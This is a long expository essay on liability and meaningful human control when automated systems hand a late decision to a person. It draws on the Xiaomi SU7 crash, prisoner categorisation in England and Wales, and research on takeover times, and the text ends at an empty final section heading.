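# Automated systems that leave the final decision to a person: late human control and liability, from self-driving cars to prisoner classification

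## Why a late handover to a person creates a liability problem

Many automated systems do most of a task and leave the last step to a person. A car steers itself along a motorway until its software cannot handle a situation, and then the driver must take the wheel. A computer works out how secure a prison a new inmate needs, and a member of staff must approve the result. Engineers and lawyers call that person the human in the loop, meaning someone whose decision or action the system requires, or allows for, between the machine's output and its effect. In *Humans in the loop*, Wagner, Kuebler and Zalnieriute (2025) count the European Union's AI Act among the rules that require human oversight of high-risk systems. They also ask what options, data and time the person gets, and what liability comes with the decision.

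Those questions become pressing when the handover is late, meaning that a person receives a decision or physical control with too little time to use it well. The person can then do little to change the outcome but is usually the easiest one to blame if harm follows.

### A driver and a prison officer

On the night of 29 March 2025, a Xiaomi SU7 electric car was travelling at 116 km/h on an expressway in Anhui, China, with its highway assistance system controlling speed and steering. Roadworks had diverted traffic into an oncoming lane. KrASIA's *Three dead in SU7 crash*, which draws on data Xiaomi released, reports that the system flagged an obstacle and began to slow the car, and that the driver took control within a second. She turned the wheel 22 degrees to the left and pressed the brake to 31 per cent, about half of what hard braking normally takes. The car hit a concrete barrier at 97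 km/h and burned, and all three people in it died. KrASIA gives the time from alert to impact as two seconds in one passage and about three in another.

Prisoner categorisation happens every week, so the prison case has no single victim or date. His Majesty's Prison and Probation Service (HMPPS) runs the prisons of England and Wales. Under its *Security Categorisation Policy Framework* (2025), most newly sentenced prisoners must be given a security category, which determines how secure a prison they go to, within ten working days. A digital service suggests a category to the officer in charge of the case, and staff must review it and change it where appropriate. HMPPS states explicitly that the service makes no decisions itself. If the officer approves a category that is too high, the prisoner may spend months under more restriction than his risk warrants, while one that is too low may place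 him in an open prison that he could walk out of.

The officer only has to confirm or change the computer's suggestion, and other staff then move the prisoner. Nobody is moved until the officer decides, so the file can wait. The driver had to take over steering and braking and make her decision at the same time. If a driver does nothing, a car at motorway speed keeps travelling towards the barrier unless its own systems stop it.

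### The chain from alert to action

Every handover runs through the same chain. The machine detects a problem and alerts a person, who has to notice the alert, understand it, decide what to do and act. The time budget is the time between the alert and the last moment at which action can prevent the harm. That moment comes before the harm itself, since a car needs room to stop. The person can prevent the harm only if

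time to notice + time to understand + time to decide + time to act ≤ time budget.

Slow detection by the machine adds nothing to the left side. It shrinks the right side, over which the person has no influence.

A rough calculation for the SU7 shows how little time a driver can have. At 116 km/h a car covers about 32 metres a second. If hard braking on a dry road slows it by 8 metres per second squared, stopping takes about 65 metres. If the alert came two seconds before impact, the barrier was about 64 metres away, which left the driver no time to react and still stop short of it. If it came three seconds before, the driver had about one second for all four steps. Swerving might have needed less room, though an engineer quoted by KrASIA called sudden steering at such speeds extremely dangerous. Earlier or harder braking would at least have made the impact less severe.

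Having enough time to react does not guarantee that a driver will act in time. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, worked out how long the hazard had been visible before 109 crashes of Tesla cars. In eight of them it was visible for less than two seconds, and the agency judged that even an attentive driver might only have made those crashes less severe. In 59 of them it was visible for five seconds or more. In a partly overlapping analysis of 135 crashes, 82 per cent of the drivers did not brake at all or braked less than a second before impact. Many of these drivers apparently had time to react but seem not to have noticed the hazard. This is evidence against any blanket claim that drivers are helpless in such crashes, but it does not explain why so many of them were not watching.

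In prisons, human control can fail even when there is plenty of time. An officer has ten working days to classify a prisoner, far longer than a driver has to take over a car on a motorway. But HMPPS acknowledges that the information available so soon after sentencing varies from prisoner to prisoner. An officer who has little information may notice the system's suggestion at once and still be unable to judge it.

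Delay also has different effects in the two settings. On the road, it uses up seconds before a single, mostly irreversible event. In prison, the harm from a wrong category builds up daily, and the delay that matters most is the wait for a correction. According to HMPPS's *Your A-D guide on prison categories*, routine reviews take place every six months for sentences between one and four years, and every year for longer sentences until the last two years, when they become six-monthly. New information can trigger an earlier review, but a mistake that nobody notices may remain for six months or a year.

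### What the driver and the officer are formally there to do

The usual scale for vehicles comes from SAE International, an engineering association. At level 0 the person does all the driving. A level 1 system helps with either steering or speed and a level 2 system with both, while the driver watches the road constantly. From level 3 upwards, according to SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the system performs the complete driving task. A level 3 driver may look away but must resume control when the vehicle signals a takeover request. A level 4 system needs no driver within set conditions, such as a mapped city district, and a level 5 system has no such conditions. *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021) lists a clearer distinction between levels 3 and 4 as a main aim of that year's revision. That distinction matters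 for allocating blame because it determines whether somebody in the car had to be ready to take over.

The SU7's system is level 2. Lew (2025), in *Xiaomi shares fall after reports of deadly SU7 car crash*, notes that such systems still require drivers to keep their hands on the wheel and watch the traffic, and that this car had issued alerts earlier in the trip because the driver apparently was not holding the wheel. On paper, the driver had been driving the whole time, so there was no handover. Yet according to the newspaper Daily Sabah, Xiaomi said that the car detected the obstacle, issued a warning and "handed control to the driver". Both descriptions fit the same few seconds, but they suggest that different people are liable.

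Prisoner classification also uses a scale. For adult men in England and Wales, category D means an open prison with minimal physical security, category C a standard closed prison, and category B a closed prison with additional security. Separate rules govern category A, the highest. In a 2019 judgment, the High Court listed the grounds for classification as the type of crime, the length of the sentence, the likelihood of escape and the danger to the public. Staff are supposed to choose the lowest category in which they can manage the prisoner's risk. HMPPS treats allocation to a particular prison as a separate step, so a category C prisoner may stay in a category B prison until a suitable place becomes free. He may not go to a prison less secure than his category, so the officer's approval sets his minimum level of security even when it does not determine which prison he goes to.

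### Three kinds of liability

Negligence is the failure to take reasonable care. Broadly, a claimant has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care, fell below the standard of a reasonable person in that position, and thereby caused foreseeable damage. Drivers owe this duty to other road users. How much control a driver had affects both whether they met the standard and whether they caused the damage. A driver is not careless for failing to do what no reasonable driver could have done in a second, and a failure to brake did not cause the damage if braking would not have prevented or reduced it. Manufacturers can also be negligent, for instance in how they test a warning.

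Under product liability, the maker of a defective product pays for the harm the defect causes, in many countries even if the maker took reasonable care. The defect may be a faulty part, a flawed design or a missing warning. Courts usually ask whether the defect existed when the product left the maker's control, and the maker often argues that the user's conduct caused the accident. An alert that leaves a driver too little time to react could be a design defect, but the maker could also cite it to show that the driver was warned.

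Public bodies such as prison services face two kinds of claim. A prisoner can ask a court to review whether a decision was lawful. If it was not, the court can quash it and the body has to decide again, but success does not by itself bring compensation. To get compensation, the prisoner normally has to show something more, such as negligence by staff or a breach of his rights, and many legal systems limit such claims against the state. Human control matters here because the law gives discretion to particular officials, and a court may have to find out whether they exercised it or merely passed on a computer's result.

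Responsibility was once simpler to assign. In 1969, police stopped Milton Packin for speeding on a New Jersey highway, and he blamed his cruise control, according to Quartz's *When your self-driving car crashes*. The judge held that a motorist who entrusts a car to an automatic device is still driving it. The case concerned a ticket, not damages, but the reasoning is easy to accept because Packin had switched the device on and set its speed.

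### Responsibility on one side, control on the other

The driver of the SU7 had also switched her system on, but she did not choose how far ahead it could detect objects, when the alert would sound, or which obstacles the automatic emergency brake would recognise. An industry insider told KrASIA that camera-based systems of this type detect objects up to about 100 metres away on a highway and become much less reliable beyond 60 metres, a distance that a car at 116 km/h covers in under two seconds. Xiaomi's manual lists construction materials among the things its collision warning may miss, but one engineer called the list a legal disclaimer that most drivers will not recall on the road. In the prison, similarly, someone other than the officer decided which facts the software uses and how it turns them into a suggestion. The person who makes the final decision therefore bears formal responsibility,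 although whoever designed the earlier steps has much of the practical control.

The mismatch between a driver's control and her liability is a matter of degree. Taking her hands off the wheel, braking softly and turning sharply are her own actions, and a court could fairly hold some of them against her. But it is a problem if her formal role decides liability before anyone has checked how much time she had to act. NHTSA found sixteen Tesla crashes into emergency and road maintenance vehicles in which Autopilot, the company's driver assistance system, gave up control on average less than one second before impact. Investigators can learn very little about such a crash from a record showing that a human was in control at the moment of collision.

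The best-known name for this pattern comes from *Moral Crumple Zones* by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the driver. Elish argues that the nearest human operator can similarly absorb the blame for a failure, which protects the technology's reputation. Her first case is the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator tank, so operators inferred it from another tank, wrongly concluded that there was too much water, and shut off the emergency pumps. This made the accident worse. But within two weeks a front-page headline blamed "human error", and the control room's layout and the plant's neglected maintenance got far less attention.

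Elish's other main case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 with 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the aircraft dropped out of its normal automatic mode, and pilots who had spent most of their careers supervising such automation had to fly by hand while many alarms sounded. They had more than four minutes, and at first they could in principle have recovered by lowering the nose, but they did not understand what was happening while there was still time to act. Elish points out that US regulations make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft. Under the certification standards she cites, an autopilot is working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over, so once it has done that, only the pilot can have failed. Responsibility is divided the same way in a level 2 car.

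Elish writes about perceived blame, mostly in the American press, and leaves legal liability aside. She also limits her claim with the case of the Therac-25, a computerised radiation machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Lawsuits and newspaper coverage focused on the manufacturer and its software. The technicians could not have known of the malfunction, and investigators had months to find the cause before the public heard of it. If she is right that people blame operators mainly after sudden, public accidents, a prison officer risks more blame for a category that is too low and leads to an escape than for one that is too high and keeps a man in the wrong prison for a year without public notice. That would push officers towards caution, to the prisoner's detriment. This is an inference from her cases, none of which comes from a prison.

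In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) explained why people so often fail when they have to take over from an automated system. She observed that designers automate what they can and leave the operator the rest, which tends to be the hard part. Skills fade without use, so the operator is less skilled than usual when an emergency demands more skill. Even a motivated person can't stay attentive for more than about half an hour to a display on which almost nothing happens. The SU7's system had been on for less than twenty minutes, so this limit alone does not explain that crash. Bainbridge saw no role for a human rescuer in failures that unfold within seconds. In her view, the response to such failures must be automatic, and nobody should build the process if that is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

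Even a person with plenty of time may accept a machine's output without enough checking. This tendency, called automation bias, is a greater risk for the prison officer than for the driver. Jones (2015), in *The Ironies of Automation Law*, gives the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an airliner with 290 civilians on board in 1988. According to Jones, the ship's automated system first identified the plane as an enemy and nobody in the crew was willing to challenge it. The US Navy's inquiry put more weight on crew members who misread correct data under stress, so the case is a weaker example of automation bias than her account suggests. When an officer does accept the output without enough checking, the approval becomes what the researcher Ben Wagner calls quasi-automation, a human decision in form only.

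Lawmakers troubled by an automated decision often respond by requiring a person somewhere in the process, or by removing one. Jones examined five such responses, from railway safety to Europe's rules on automated decisions, and concluded that they tended to undermine the values or goals they were meant to serve. Five selected cases cannot prove that such laws always fail, but they suggest that adding a person without asking what that person can do in the role is a poor way to improve safety.

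## Deciding whether a person should have the last word

Before anyone sets an alert time or designs a screen, whoever builds or buys an automated system has to decide whether a person should have the last word. Policymakers tend to skip this step. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in a law article also titled *Humans in the Loop*, observe that even policymakers who deliberately require a person rarely explain what they want that person to do. The oldest way to decide is to compare what people and machines are good at.

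### Dividing the work by strengths

In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts gave the designers of air traffic control a list of what people excel at and what machines excel at. He rated machines better at routine, repetitive work and people better at improvising. In a version that the US Department of Defense published in 1987, the strengths of machines included doing many things at once, and those of people included reacting to unexpected, unlikely events. Engineers call these Fitts lists, or MABA-MABA lists, short for "men are better at, machines are better at". A designer who uses one gives each task to the person or the machine, depending on which does it better.

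The list assigns unlikely events to people, so by that method the driver of the SU7 was the right choice to handle a motorway lane that suddenly ran into a barrier at roadworks. But the list is meant for a person who is alert and already knows what is going on, not one who has been supervising a car for a quarter of an hour and then gets two or three seconds' notice.

Crootof and her co-authors call this mistake the MABA-MABA trap. A lawmaker notices that algorithms are brittle, meaning they fail on cases slightly different from those their designers had in mind, and adds a person because people are flexible. But the combination is a new system with faults that neither had alone. The person can slow the machine down, and their biases can make its decisions inconsistent. The machine can also run too fast for the person to use the judgement they were added to provide.

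The captain of the American destroyer USS John S. McCain ran its new navigation system in manual mode because the system kept going wrong. He did not know that manual mode, which seems an obvious way to give people more control, switched off safeguards and let helmsmen transfer the steering between stations without realising it. A display showed which station was steering, but the type was so small that neither helmsman noticed. In August 2017 the ship turned unexpectedly into another vessel and ten sailors died. The Navy charged the captain with homicide and later committed nearly half a billion dollars to a modified version of the same system.

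Adding a person can still help. Michigan's unemployment agency used a program called MIDAS that accused people of benefit fraud and then took money from their wages and tax refunds, without human involvement. An audit later found that 93 per cent of its findings were wrong. Of the accusations that a person had reviewed and let through, 44 per cent were still wrong. The reviewers probably caught many errors, but the two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, so the gap is not an exact measure of the reviewers' effect.

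### What the person is there to do

Crootof and colleagues suggest starting from the person's role, and they list nine roles. The most familiar is correcting errors. A person may catch a plain factual error, adjust a result that is right on average but wrong in a particular case, or counteract a bias. Their example of the second kind is a medical program that assumes blood transfusions are available when it estimates the risk of an operation, although the patient is a Jehovah's Witness who will refuse one. To correct a result, a person needs the power to change it and enough information and time to know when to do so. A driver with two seconds left can correct only a gross error visible through the windscreen, while a prison officer with ten working days could in principle make all three kinds of correction, if the file contains enough information.

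A person can also provide resilience by taking over or stopping the system when the machine breaks down. A late handover serves this purpose only if it leaves the person enough time to act. When the reaction must be very fast, Crootof and colleagues accept that an automatic fail-safe may be safer than handing control back to a person.

Two further roles concern the person whom the decision affects. The first is to justify the decision, so that a prisoner can decide whether to accept it or fight it. Whoever gives the reasons must understand how the machine reached its output, but may not need the power to change it. The second is to respect the affected person's dignity. On the strong version of this argument, a decision by a human is itself a form of respect. On the weaker version, it is enough that somebody listens, takes account of circumstances and can reconsider. Neither role applies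 much to a car approaching a barrier. In a prison, an officer who comes in at the end can still fill both, provided there is time to read the file and hear from the prisoner.

Friction, the deliberate slowing of a process, suits only processes that can wait. It would make sense for a transfer to a more secure prison but not for emergency braking. A person in an interface role, who enters data into the system or explains its results, can do that after the decision, so the role doesn't justify giving anyone the last word.

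The remaining three roles require much less. A "stand-in" is there to show that somebody has done something about the risks of automation. A "warm body" is there because the organisation, or a union, wants to preserve the job. In the third role, the person is there so that someone is accountable. This is legitimate if the person has the power, information, judgement and time to make the decision. Otherwise the person only has to be present, and is what Elish and a co-author have called a liability sponge.

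So as the time left to act shrinks, a person can fill fewer roles, and increasingly only those that require just sitting in the seat. Few companies will admit to employing someone for such a role. Crootof and colleagues propose that regulators require designers to declare the person's intended role, and that a refusal or a misleading answer could bring a fine or count as a sign of bad faith in court. A buyer can ask what the role is without waiting for a law. If the maker of an automated lorry answers that the driver is there to correct errors, the buyer can ask which errors, and how many seconds before impact the driver will learn of them.

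### Seven signs of a rubber stamp

A person's declared role may not match their real one. Wagner (2019), in *Liable, but Not in Control?*, offers a way to recognise quasi-automation, in which a person rubber-stamps the machine's output. His examples include drivers, Facebook contractors who get a few seconds to judge each post, and police officers who search air passengers flagged by an algorithm. The officers are free in theory to ignore a flag, but Wagner thinks they are highly unlikely to do so, partly because the police use each search to test whether the algorithm is flagging the right people. The European border agency Frontex has put the average time for judging a traveller at 12 seconds.

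His seven criteria appear below. The last column gives examples of evidence that an assessor could look for.

| Criterion | What points to quasi-automation | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Time | The person has little time for the task | Minutes per case, or seconds between the alert and the last useful action |
| Qualification | The person lacks the skills for this specific task | Training in the errors this machine makes |
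| Liability | The person faces heavy liability if the system fails | Who pays or loses a job, and what they could have changed |
| Support | The person gets little help with demanding or distressing work | Staffing levels, breaks, counselling |
| Adaptation | The person must adapt to the machine | Whether users can alter the screens or the pace of work |
| Information | The person cannot see all the relevant facts | What the screen shows, compared with what the decision depends on |
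| Authority | The person cannot change the result, or hardly ever does | Written powers, and the record of changes |

Wagner says which way each criterion points but sets no thresholds or weights. Adding up a score would be a mistake, because several of the criteria look like separate necessary conditions. The SU7's driver had complete authority over the steering wheel, but that did not make up for the lack of time. Many prison officers, by contrast, will have days to decide but an incomplete file. Authority is also hard to assess. When someone in a prison almost never disagrees with a machine, that person may be a rubber stamp or the machine may almost always be right, and no one can tell which from the number of overrides alone.

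On the criterion of liability, Wagner argues that the more liability an organisation places on the operator, the more likely it is that the operator is there to absorb it. This is surprising, because one might expect a person who is liable for mistakes to have real power to avoid them. The border police he describes are an example. They answer personally for searches that the algorithm in effect chose, while he finds no framework for holding the algorithm's developers liable.

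Heavy liability is not a reliable general test, however, of whether a person is there for show. Surgeons bear heavy liability, and nobody thinks they are there for show. Facebook's moderators are one of Wagner's clearest cases of quasi-automation, but his account of them mentions no heavy personal liability. Wagner also holds that people with more agency should accept more liability, so in a system that followed his advice, heavy liability would be a sign of real control. Some evidence also suggests that accountability makes people check more carefully. *Algorithmic Decision-Making and the Control Problem* (Zerilli, Knott and colleagues, 2019) cites an experiment from 2000 in which participants showed less automation bias when the researchers held them accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. A later review warned that this result was not conclusive.

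The criterion works better as a comparison between what happens to a person who wrongly follows the machine and what happens to one who wrongly overrides it. Crootof and colleagues describe American doctors who must consult an algorithm's score before prescribing opioids. The company behind the score insists that it does not replace the doctor's judgement, but a doctor who prescribes to a patient with a high score risks prosecution. When only disagreement is dangerous, the person has a strong reason to agree, even if the manual allows discretion. Wagner prefers the "just culture" model of European aviation law, which protects front-line staff from punishment for decisions that match their training and experience, but not for gross negligence.

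Rubber-stamping also misleads the people affected by a decision. Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser (2019), in *Strange Loops*, distinguish between having a person in the loop and appearing to have one. They use the term "skeuomorphic humanity" for cases where a person seems to be deciding but a machine actually is. (A skeuomorph is a design that imitates an older one, like the shutter sound on a phone camera.) In their view, this deprives people of a meaningful chance to contest decisions and makes it harder for the public to debate whether it wants the automation. A prisoner who believes that an officer considered his case will try to persuade the officer, even though he may need to challenge a software rule that also affects hundreds of other prisoners.

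### How the machine may call on the person

Wagner's criteria mostly concern the person's circumstances. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) instead analyses the structure of the process, using the oracle machine from the theory of computation. An oracle machine is a computer program that can pause, send a question to an outside source called the oracle, and continue with the answer. Here the oracle is the person. The program needs no information about how the person reaches an answer, and the person need not be right or consistent.

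What matters is how many real questions the program asks. A question is real only if different answers lead to different sets of possible results. The option of halting the machine does not count. Write x for the case at hand, f for the person's way of answering, and g and h for steps that the machine computes. There are then three main set-ups:

- Trivial monitoring: the result is g(x), or nothing if the person stops the machine.
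- Endpoint action: the result is f(h(x)). The machine prepares the case, asks one real question at the end, and the answer is the result.
- Involved interaction: the machine asks h₁(x) and gets the answer a₁, uses it to form the next question h₂(x, a₁), gets a₂, and so on, with no limit fixed in advance.

A route planner could involve the driver in three ways. In the first set-up, it offers one route to accept or reject. In the second, it offers several to choose from. In the third, the driver and the program work out the journey together, from the departure time to the number of stops. The difference between the last two is partly practical. Twenty yes-or-no questions can distinguish 2²⁰ options, more than a million, and a single list at the end would need an entry for each.

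HMPPS's digital service looks like endpoint action, since the officer receives a suggested category and may change it. It would still formally be endpoint action if the officer approved every suggestion, even though the outcomes would be the same as with no officer. The classification therefore describes what a system allows a person to do, which is worth knowing before buying one, but not whether people actually do it.

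The scheme also leaves out time. In the theory, an oracle answers instantly, so a handover with a minute to spare and one with a fifth of a second to spare belong to the same class. Chiodo and colleagues recognise that people are not abstract oracles, and they deal with the practical side in a separate list of five kinds of failure:

- failures of the machine, such as unexpected inputs or biased outputs;
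- failures of process, including late notification, too little reaction time and too little power to intervene;
- failures of the interface, such as outputs that the person cannot understand;
- failures of the person, such as fatigue or automation bias;
- outside pressures, such as unreasonable laws or workplace demands.

They apply the list to the 2018 crash in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian. The system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but had no category for someone crossing the road outside a crosswalk, and spent about four seconds labelling her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else. It predicted a collision only 1.5 seconds before impact and warned the safety driver with 0.2 seconds left, which is roughly a human reaction time. The driver took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit. She had looked down about six seconds before impact, allegedly at her phone, so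 she did fail to watch the road. But the car had been driving itself for 19 minutes without requiring anything of her, and the warning came too late to help even an attentive driver who was relying on it.

Chiodo and colleagues class this as trivial monitoring, because the driver could interrupt the system but could not alter its reasoning. The label fairly describes how little the system required her to do, but it is debatable, since a driver who steers around somebody has done more than press stop.

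The paper's most disputable result is what it calls an unavoidable trade-off between explaining a decision and assigning responsibility for it. If the machine consults a person many times, each question reveals something about what the machine is doing, and one large black box becomes a chain of smaller ones. But the longer the chain, the harder it is to tell which answer or stretch of computation caused the harm. If the machine asks only one question, at the end, investigators can easily identify what the person did, but everything before that stays opaque.

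Even with a full log, investigators can't always tell what would have happened if the person had given a different answer. If they rerun the program with one answer changed, the machine may ask new questions, and nobody knows how the person would have answered them. With only three or four fixed questions, investigators could explore every branch. The trade-off is therefore a matter of degree, and Chiodo and colleagues deliberately left such limited exchanges out of their analysis. At the other end, where the person only approves a decision, responsibility can look clearer than it is. Investigators can easily establish that an officer clicked "approve", but this is little evidence of whether the officer deserves the blame.

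They advise aiming for more than trivial monitoring and, where the law demands meaningful oversight, moving towards involved interaction. Prisons have time for this. Before calculating anything, the software could prompt the officer to judge whether an old escape attempt is still relevant. In a car about to crash, the driver has no time for additional questions.

### Why a good machine is hard to supervise

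Better engineering does not remove the problem, and up to a point makes it worse. Zerilli and colleagues use the term "control problem" for the tendency of people who supervise a reliable automated system to become complacent, rely on it too much, or doubt their own judgement when they disagree with it. Bainbridge described lapses of attention and fading skills, but the person may also be unable to follow what the machine is doing, or may trust it too much. Zerilli and colleagues concentrate on excessive trust, which affects experts as well as novices and which training does little to reduce. Adding a second supervisor doesn't appear to help either, because people make less effort when they share a task.

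The danger depends on how reliable the system is. When a system often fails, people keep watching it. When it almost never fails, they stop watching, but the lapse rarely matters. The worst systems to supervise are reliable enough that people stop watching but still fail often enough for the lapse to matter. Zerilli and colleagues placed the self-driving cars of 2019 in this middle range and automatic gearboxes safely above it.

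They doubt that anyone can cure the tendency, so they propose designing around it. In high-stakes work, an automated tool should generally not replace a person unless it is significantly better than a proficient human at that task. If the tool is not good enough to make the whole decision, designers should divide the decision into parts, automate those that a machine handles almost perfectly, and leave people with parts that keep them fully occupied, so that nobody has to sit and watch a machine. The main exception is a tool that is plainly imperfect but provides information that people lack, such as a statistical estimate of reoffending. People can use it as one input, with great caution, and they need to be more cautious as the tool improves and they begin to trust it.

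Their model case is New Zealand's public accident insurer, which handles about two million claims a year and accepts around 96 per cent of them. Under the system it planned to introduce at the end of 2018, software checks each claim for completeness, identifies the type of accident, and estimates from 12 million earlier claims whether the insurer should accept it. The software can approve claims but not refuse them. Any claim it does not approve goes to a member of staff, who has to assess the case themselves because the software gives no verdict to endorse.

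This arrangement resembles a Fitts list, since people and software each get the tasks they do best. It escapes the MABA-MABA trap only because neither supervises the other. It would be harder to copy in a prison. If the insurer's software is too generous, the insurer loses some money. If software could place prisoners in open conditions but had to refer every other case to staff, no prisoner would be held in stricter conditions by software alone, but its mistakes could put the public at risk. A prison service would have to find decisions where mistaken leniency would do little harm, and there may not be many.

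### The case for keeping people out

If a machine becomes clearly better than people, giving a person the last word may do harm. Lobel (2024), in *Automation Rights*, argues that the law should then give people a right to demand automation, impose a duty to provide it, and in some circumstances prohibit human intervention. She finds it perverse that lawmakers insist most firmly on human involvement where the stakes are highest, because human errors do the most harm there.

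She objects that critics list AI's failures in absolute terms and seldom compare them with those of the people it would replace. She wants lawmakers to compare the two on six points: current performance, the ability to serve many people, opacity, how easily anyone can trace a failure, prospects for improvement, and the liability rules that apply. She attributes the present double standard to biases such as a preference for the status quo and people's inflated view of their own abilities. In 2023, California's legislature passed a bill requiring a human safety driver in self-driving lorries, but Governor Newsom vetoed it. She thinks he was right, because a driver who can override the system may make the lorry less safe. She also asks lawmakers to keep the question of safety separate from that of lost jobs, much as Crootof and colleagues want warm-body roles to be acknowledged openly.

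This is a strong argument for decisions that take seconds, and Bainbridge had reached a similar conclusion about failures that happen too fast for a person to intervene. Some of Lobel's evidence supports her conclusion only weakly. She cites a figure that human error accounts for 94 per cent of serious crashes, but it does not measure how many new crashes automated vehicles would cause. Her aviation example is a rule that lets aircraft fly as little as 1,000 feet apart vertically if they are on autopilot. That rule takes routine control away from the pilots, but trained pilots remain on board. The child-welfare software she praises assists caseworkers, so its success does not support removing them.

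The best reply is that a person can have roles other than improving accuracy. Crootof and colleagues argue that even if an algorithm predicted reoffending better than a judge, which they consider a very big "if", the value of having a human decide and give reasons might still justify keeping the judge. They cite a 2021 study in which people considered legal decisions less legitimate the more AI was involved, although the source of the data mattered far more to them. This reply is weak for self-driving cars, because a pedestrian's interest is in not being hit, whoever or whatever is steering. It is much stronger for prisoner classification, because the state is passing judgement on the prisoner. But it supports keeping an officer only if the officer really considers the case, since one who simply approves the system's recommendation gives the prisoner neither respect nor reasons.

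Lobel's test is also hard to apply to prisons, because showing that a machine outperforms an officer requires counting the mistakes of both. When a prisoner absconds from an open prison, the decision clearly went wrong, but no record shows an error when someone who would never have run away spends two years in a closed one. Software trained and tested on such records could look more accurate than the staff while still keeping people in closed prisons unnecessarily, which is the mistake prisoners have most reason to complain about.

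## Calculating the time a driver has and the time a driver needs

Designers who rely on a driver to take over from an automated system can calculate whether the driver would have time to stop the car. They need to know how long the driver takes to respond and how much distance the car needs to stop. They can work out the stopping distance from physics, but response times come from experiments and vary so much between people that the result often depends on whose response time the designers use.

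### How much warning a car must give

A car that brakes steadily at a rate a from a speed v needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop. At its original speed it would have covered that distance in v/(2a) seconds. The alert must therefore come at least this long before the car would reach the obstacle:

warning needed = response time + v/(2a)

The stop itself lasts twice as long, v/a seconds, but a car that is slowing down covers only half the ground.

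The second term is 1.4 seconds for a car travelling at 19.8 metres per second (about 44 mph) and braking firmly at 7 metres per second squared. A driver who responds in 2.5 seconds therefore needs 3.9 seconds of warning, and one who takes 10 seconds to respond needs 11.4. The table also includes the speed of the Xiaomi SU7 in Anhui.

| Response time | Warning needed at 19.8 m/s (71 km/h) | Warning needed at 32.2 m/s (116 km/h) |
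|---|---|---|
| 2.5 s | 3.9 s, or 78 m | 4.8 s, or 155 m |
| 7 s | 8.4 s, or 167 m | 9.3 s, or 300 m |
| 10 s | 11.4 s, or 226 m | 12.3 s, or 396 m |

These figures assume a stationary obstacle, a dry road and a car that keeps its speed until the driver acts. On a wet road that limits deceleration to 4 metres per second squared, the second term at the lower speed rises from 1.4 to 2.5 seconds. If the obstacle is a slower vehicle moving at a steady speed, v is the difference between the two speeds.

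At the SU7's speed, the 100-metre camera range that KrASIA's insider gave is too short even for a driver who responds in 2.5 seconds. Warnings of ten seconds or more are realistic mainly for things known in advance, such as a motorway exit or roadworks on the car's map.

Researchers often use "time budget" more broadly, to mean the whole time from the alert until the car would reach the obstacle. If that is seven seconds at 120 km/h, the driver has about 4.6 seconds to respond and still stop in time.

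### How researchers measure the response

The international standard ISO 21959 defines takeover time as the interval from the takeover request to the start of manual driving. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025) reviewed 100 papers in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* and found that researchers interpret "the start of manual driving" in two ways. Some measure to the moment the driver's hands return to the wheel or press a button. Others measure to the first deliberate input, usually a steering angle of more than 2 degrees or a brake pedal pressed more than 10 per cent of the way down. Liang and colleagues prefer the second measure because returning the hands to the wheel is close to a reflex and takes about the same time in easy and difficult situations.

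Most of the evidence comes from driving simulators, where researchers can repeat the same emergency for every participant without hurting anyone. Participants know they are safe, so they may hurry less than they would on a road. Test-track studies use real cars, but the events are scripted and the groups are small. On public roads, researchers can't stage an emergency, so they either ask drivers to take over when there is no danger or wait for them to take over by themselves.

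Eriksson, Banks and Stanton (2017), in *Transition to Manual*, ran much the same experiment with 26 people in a simulator and 12 in a Tesla on English motorways. A voice told drivers to take back control once they felt it was safe, in situations that were not urgent. The median time was 4.56 seconds in the simulator and 3.08 on the road, and the slowest responses took 25.75 and 15.41 seconds. The two sets of times correlated strongly, so simulators seem fairly reliable for finding which conditions slow people down, but less so for predicting the exact number of seconds. The motorway drivers also had extra training, a safety driver beside them and a new request every 30 to 45 seconds, which probably kept them more alert than an owner driving home from work.

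Trained professionals respond faster still. Eriksson and colleagues cite Google's figure of 0.84 seconds for its test drivers, across 272 failures of its prototype cars on public roads. But those drivers' job was to watch for failures, so their response times are a poor guide to those of a level 3 driver, who may legitimately be reading.

### What speeds drivers up and slows them down

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019), the largest synthesis, collected 520 average take-over times from 129 studies. These averages ranged from under one second to 19.8 seconds, with an overall mean of about 2.7 seconds. The participants with the slowest average had a 60-second countdown.

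To separate the causes, Zhang and colleagues built a statistical model around a typical experiment, in which a level 3 car makes an audible request in an urgent situation to a driver who is looking at something other than the road and holding nothing. In the model, that driver needs an average of 2.15 seconds to take over. Holding a device raises the average to 2.71 seconds, a request without sound to 2.66, and having to account for other traffic to 2.58. Low urgency has the largest effect, raising it to 3.43. The driver's age made no consistent difference.

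Urgency complicates every comparison between studies. Drivers who have time use it to check a mirror or shift in the seat, so a long takeover time may reflect care, while a short one may reflect danger. In *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving*, Sekadakis and Yannis (2025) covered 51 studies of level 2 and level 3 systems and associated takeover alerts with times almost 65 per cent shorter. They also found that shorter times went with harsher acceleration and more wandering within the lane, so a manufacturer that advertises fast takeovers may have shown only that its alarm frightens drivers.

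Drivers in Zhang and colleagues' data also responded about a second faster to their second takeover than to their first. Because 92 of the 129 studies tested the same people under several conditions, an owner taking over for the first time will probably be slower than the published averages.

### Designing for the slow drivers

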